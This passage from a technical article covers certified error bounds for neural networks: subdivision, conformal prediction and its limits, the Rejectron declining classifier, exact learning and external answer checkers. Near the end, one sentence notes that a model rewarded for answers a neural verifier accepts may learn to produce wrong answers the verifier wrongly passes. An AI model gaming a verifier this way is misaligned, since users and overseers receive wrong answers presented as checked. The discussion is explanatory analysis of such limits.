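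The one-dimensional experiments covered 100 deep and 100 wide networks, before and after training on a narrow peak. In the two-dimensional experiments, the networks learned a disc with a smooth edge, and the algorithm put most of its small boxes along that edge. The gap fell at roughly the predicted rate in each case. For norms that include derivatives, the gap was initially about ten times larger for the deep networks trained on the peak than for the wide ones.

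The number of rounds is a poor measure of the computation required, because halving a box along every axis produces $2^d$ pieces, which is 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. A grid with 20 intervals per coordinate has 400 boxes in two dimensions and about 10 trillion in ten. For CIFAR-10 images, one cut per coordinate would produce about $10^{925}$ boxes. Concentrating on the worst boxes saves work when a function is flat almost everywhere, but it doesn't remove this growth in general. According to the paper, an earlier family of methods for rigorous integration has worked for up to about eight variables.

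The computed norms have finite $p$, but subdivision can also bound the uniform norm, since the largest upper bound on $|f|$ across all boxes holds for every input. The same paper mentions an earlier method, $\partial$-CROWN, that takes a similar approach to certifying the largest residual of a physics-informed network.

### What the network has to be compared with

A norm of the network $f$ measures the size of its outputs, not their error. To certify an error, the algorithm must bound the difference $f - u$, which requires the correct function $u$ in a form it can bound on every box.

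For the physics formulas in the experiments of Mulle and colleagues, this would be straightforward, because each formula consists of operations with known interval bounds. It would also work for a student network that copies a teacher if the teacher's weights are available, because the difference between the two networks is itself a network.

A network trained to solve a differential equation can be checked against the equation even when the true solution is unknown. The paper applies its method to the residual of a physics-informed network on a square, which measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation. It uses interval bounds on the network's second derivatives instead of sampling the residual, and so certifies how closely the network satisfies the equation inside the square. Bounding the error in the solution requires a separate stability theorem and control of the boundary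 conditions, and a small average residual isn't always enough.

Nobody has a formula for the correct label of every photograph, so robustness certificates assume that the true label stays the same within a small distance of a labelled picture. They can therefore guarantee correctness only near pictures that a person has already labelled.

### Guarantees that hold on average over inputs

Conformal prediction needs neither the network's weights nor a formula for the correct function. It produces a range of outputs that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a network that predicts numbers, one sets aside 999 examples that played no part in training and records the pointwise error on each. Let $q$ be the 900th smallest of these errors. The range for a new input $x$ is

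$$f(x) - q \quad\text{to}\quad f(x) + q.$$

If the new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest.

This guarantee holds for any network, however bad, but only on average over inputs, so the range may be unlikely to contain the truth for a particular input. For the network with the bad cube in ten dimensions, all 999 calibration errors are almost certain to be zero, which makes $q$ zero. The range then contains the truth with a probability of $1 - 10^{-10}$ over all inputs, but never for an input inside the cube.

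Could a better method guarantee 90% at every single input? Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no useful one can. The argument hides a change between the samples, as in the lower bound for ReLU networks. Choose any input $x$ that has no positive probability by itself, and a tiny region around it with probability $\epsilon$. Now change the correct output in that region to an arbitrary number $y$. With $n$ examples, the chance that any of them falls in the region is at most $n\epsilon$, so the method nearly always sees the same data as before. Because it must cover the truth after the change, its range near $x$ has to contain $y$ with a probability of at least

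$$0.9 - n\epsilon.$$

Since $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small and $y$ can be any number, the range must contain each number with a probability of at least 90%, so its expected length is infinite. For a choice between "cat" and "truck", the method would have to return both labels at least 80% of the time.

Smoothness assumptions rule out such changes and can restore useful ranges. Calibrating separately on each group can also guarantee coverage within groups chosen in advance, such as men and women or different hospitals, but the groups can't be as small as single inputs. At a 90% level, a group needs at least nine calibration examples to get a finite range, and more for a stable one.

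Filters that use conformal methods against hallucinations have the same limit. Such a filter might split a language model's answer into separate claims, score its confidence in each and delete those that score below a threshold. Calibration can set the threshold so that at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim. If one request in ten is about an obscure person, the filter could meet that target while leaving a false claim in every answer to those requests and none in the others. The guarantee would then not protect a user who asks only about obscure people. A filter can also meet the target by deleting nearly everything, so the guarantee means little unless we also know what share of true claims the filter keeps. CHEM, the measure of hallucination in reconstructed images, calibrates its intervals in the same way and has the same limit.

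### Allowing a model to decline

Conformal coverage also fails if the test inputs differ from the calibration data. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved guarantees for classifiers that may decline to answer. These guarantees hold for arbitrary test inputs, including ones that an attacker chooses after inspecting the classifier.

An attacker who finds one error can fill the whole test set with copies of it, so any classifier that must always answer can have an error rate of 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner see the unlabelled test inputs, as a batch, before it decides which ones to answer. Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the correct function belongs to a known class and works as follows:

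1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the $n$ labelled training examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with $h$ on all training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the $n$ test inputs.
3. If there is one, decline every input on which the two disagree, and search again among the remaining inputs.
4. Stop when no such classifier exists.

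The correct function is itself one of the candidates in the second step. So when the search stops, $h$ can be wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs. The algorithm never declines a training example, so with enough data it rarely declines new inputs of the same kind. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, both the error rate on the arbitrary test set and the rate of declined answers on ordinary inputs are at most

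$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. A linear classifier with ten inputs has $d = 11$. With 100,000 training examples and as many test inputs, the bound is about 6% for $\delta = 0.01$. With a million of each, it is about 2%. For a class with $d = 100{,}000$, getting the bound down to 5% requires about 2.6 billion of each.

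The second rate covers only ordinary inputs, because no limit on declined answers can hold for arbitrary inputs. If a test set contains only things absent from the training data, the classifier may have to decline all of them. The share of declined test inputs is at most the share of declined ordinary inputs plus the total variation distance between the test and ordinary distributions, which is 1 if they don't overlap.

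This comes closer to a guarantee for every input than conformal prediction does. If an attacker submits only copies of one input that $h$ gets wrong, the algorithm must decline it. But the algorithm can still give a wrong answer to an input that appears once among 100,000 others. Guaranteeing no errors at all is far harder. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Kivinen's result that a learner that must never err and rarely decline needs exponentially many examples, even when the class is as simple as rectangles and inputs are drawn uniformly.

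They also prove that the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ is the best possible for some function classes, while ordinary learning achieves about $d/n$. If even the best function in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and declined answers below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. Ignoring constants, that is about 10% for $\eta = 1\%$.

In small experiments with handwritten letters, a variant of the algorithm trained on lower-case letters usually declined to classify capitals and inputs that an attacker had repeated. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that declining can be unfair. For example, a face classifier trained mainly on light-skinned people might decline to classify dark-skinned people far more often. They recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

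### The case for exact learning

Some tasks leave no room for a small error rate. In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind argue that AI systems meant to reason should aim for correctness on all well-formed inputs. They call this exact learning, a term that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. If each input has one correct answer $u(x)$ and $\ell$ measures the loss, the goal is to minimise

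$$\sup_x\ \ell\big(f(x), u(x)\big)$$

instead of the average loss. This is a form of uniform error, and it equals the worst average loss under any distribution of inputs.

György and colleagues demand correctness on every input only for tasks with clear rules, such as arithmetic, tax calculations or checking a proof. They exclude image and speech recognition, where data alone define the right answer. They argue that nobody knows the distribution of future questions for tasks with rules, so a low average error under the training distribution is the wrong target. In their view, developers who add data whenever a model fails a new test are already implicitly pursuing correctness on every input.

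Learning a rule that is correct on every input can be much harder than learning one with low average error. For example, two linear classifiers compare a pair of whole numbers, each written with $m$ binary digits. One answers "yes" if the first number is larger than the second, and the other also answers "yes" if they are equal. On random pairs, the classifiers disagree with probability $2^{-m}$. With 32 digits, any learner that sees fewer than $2^{31}$ random examples (about 2.1 billion) has at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify at least one of them. But a learner that confuses the two has an average error of only $2^{-32}$.

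A maximum-margin learner, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples, can learn any linear classifier on $d$ binary inputs exactly from at most $2d + 2$ well-chosen examples. For the 64 digits of the two numbers, 130 examples are enough. But someone who already knows the correct rule must choose them, and the set depends on the learner. György and colleagues expect that so few examples would work badly for a neural network.

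They also recommend teaching a procedure instead of only its results. They trained a transformer to decide whether a statement follows from a list of rules and facts. Earlier work had found that what a model learned from problems generated one way didn't carry over to problems generated another way. When the training data included each step of the deduction, accuracy reached 100% on test problems generated the same way as the training problems and 99.9% on those generated differently. That is a large improvement, but the model still failed on one in 1,000 of the latter, so it had not learned the task exactly.

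György and colleagues accept that larger models and more data might remove the remaining errors for all practical purposes, and that newer models often fix reported failures. But they argue that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. This is a good argument for extremely low error rates in dangerous settings, but correctness on every input is a stronger demand. A system that answers one of $10^{30}$ possible questions wrongly fails that criterion, and so does a system that is always wrong, so the criterion can't help anyone choose between them.

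It is also hard to verify that a model is correct on every input. Two 32-bit numbers have $2^{64}$ possible combinations, about 18 billion billion, and natural language allows many ways of asking the same question. György and colleagues hope for progress in formal verification and interpretability, and point out that a goal can guide research even if nobody can confirm that a given model has reached it. That is fair, but a user who needs a guarantee still needs that confirmation.

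Exact learning can't supply missing facts either, so a model can meet the criterion on questions about unknown birthdays only if "I don't know" counts as an acceptable answer.

### Checking the output instead of the model

Another objection is that the model doesn't have to be exact if something else checks its answers. If a system releases an answer only after an exact test confirms it, every released answer is correct, whatever the input. A bad model then leaves more questions unanswered but doesn't cause wrong answers to be released. The test examines one output at a time, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

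Such tests exist for many problems. Multiplying the factors checks a proposed factorisation, and a short program can count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In mathematics, a proof checker verifies that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. György and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024 that searches for formal proofs. If the problem is already in formal language, a failure of the learned part can slow the search but can't produce a wrong proof.

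Questions in ordinary language must first be translated into formal language, and a model that does the translating can make mistakes. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that translated 76% of statements correctly on familiar kinds of problem and 46% on unfamiliar ones. If the translation is wrong, the checker will correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. A person can compare the translation with the original question, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

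The test must also be exact. Software that passes a thousand trial runs is guaranteed correct only on those runs. Some systems use a second neural network as the verifier, but it can have local errors too. If training rewards the original model for answers that the verifier accepts, the model may learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier mistakenly accepts.

Checking a fact about the world requires a trusted source. An official register can confirm a birthday, though the register may contain errors. If a lesion doesn't affect the scan, no calculation on the reconstructed image can test whether it is there, and confirming it takes another measurement.
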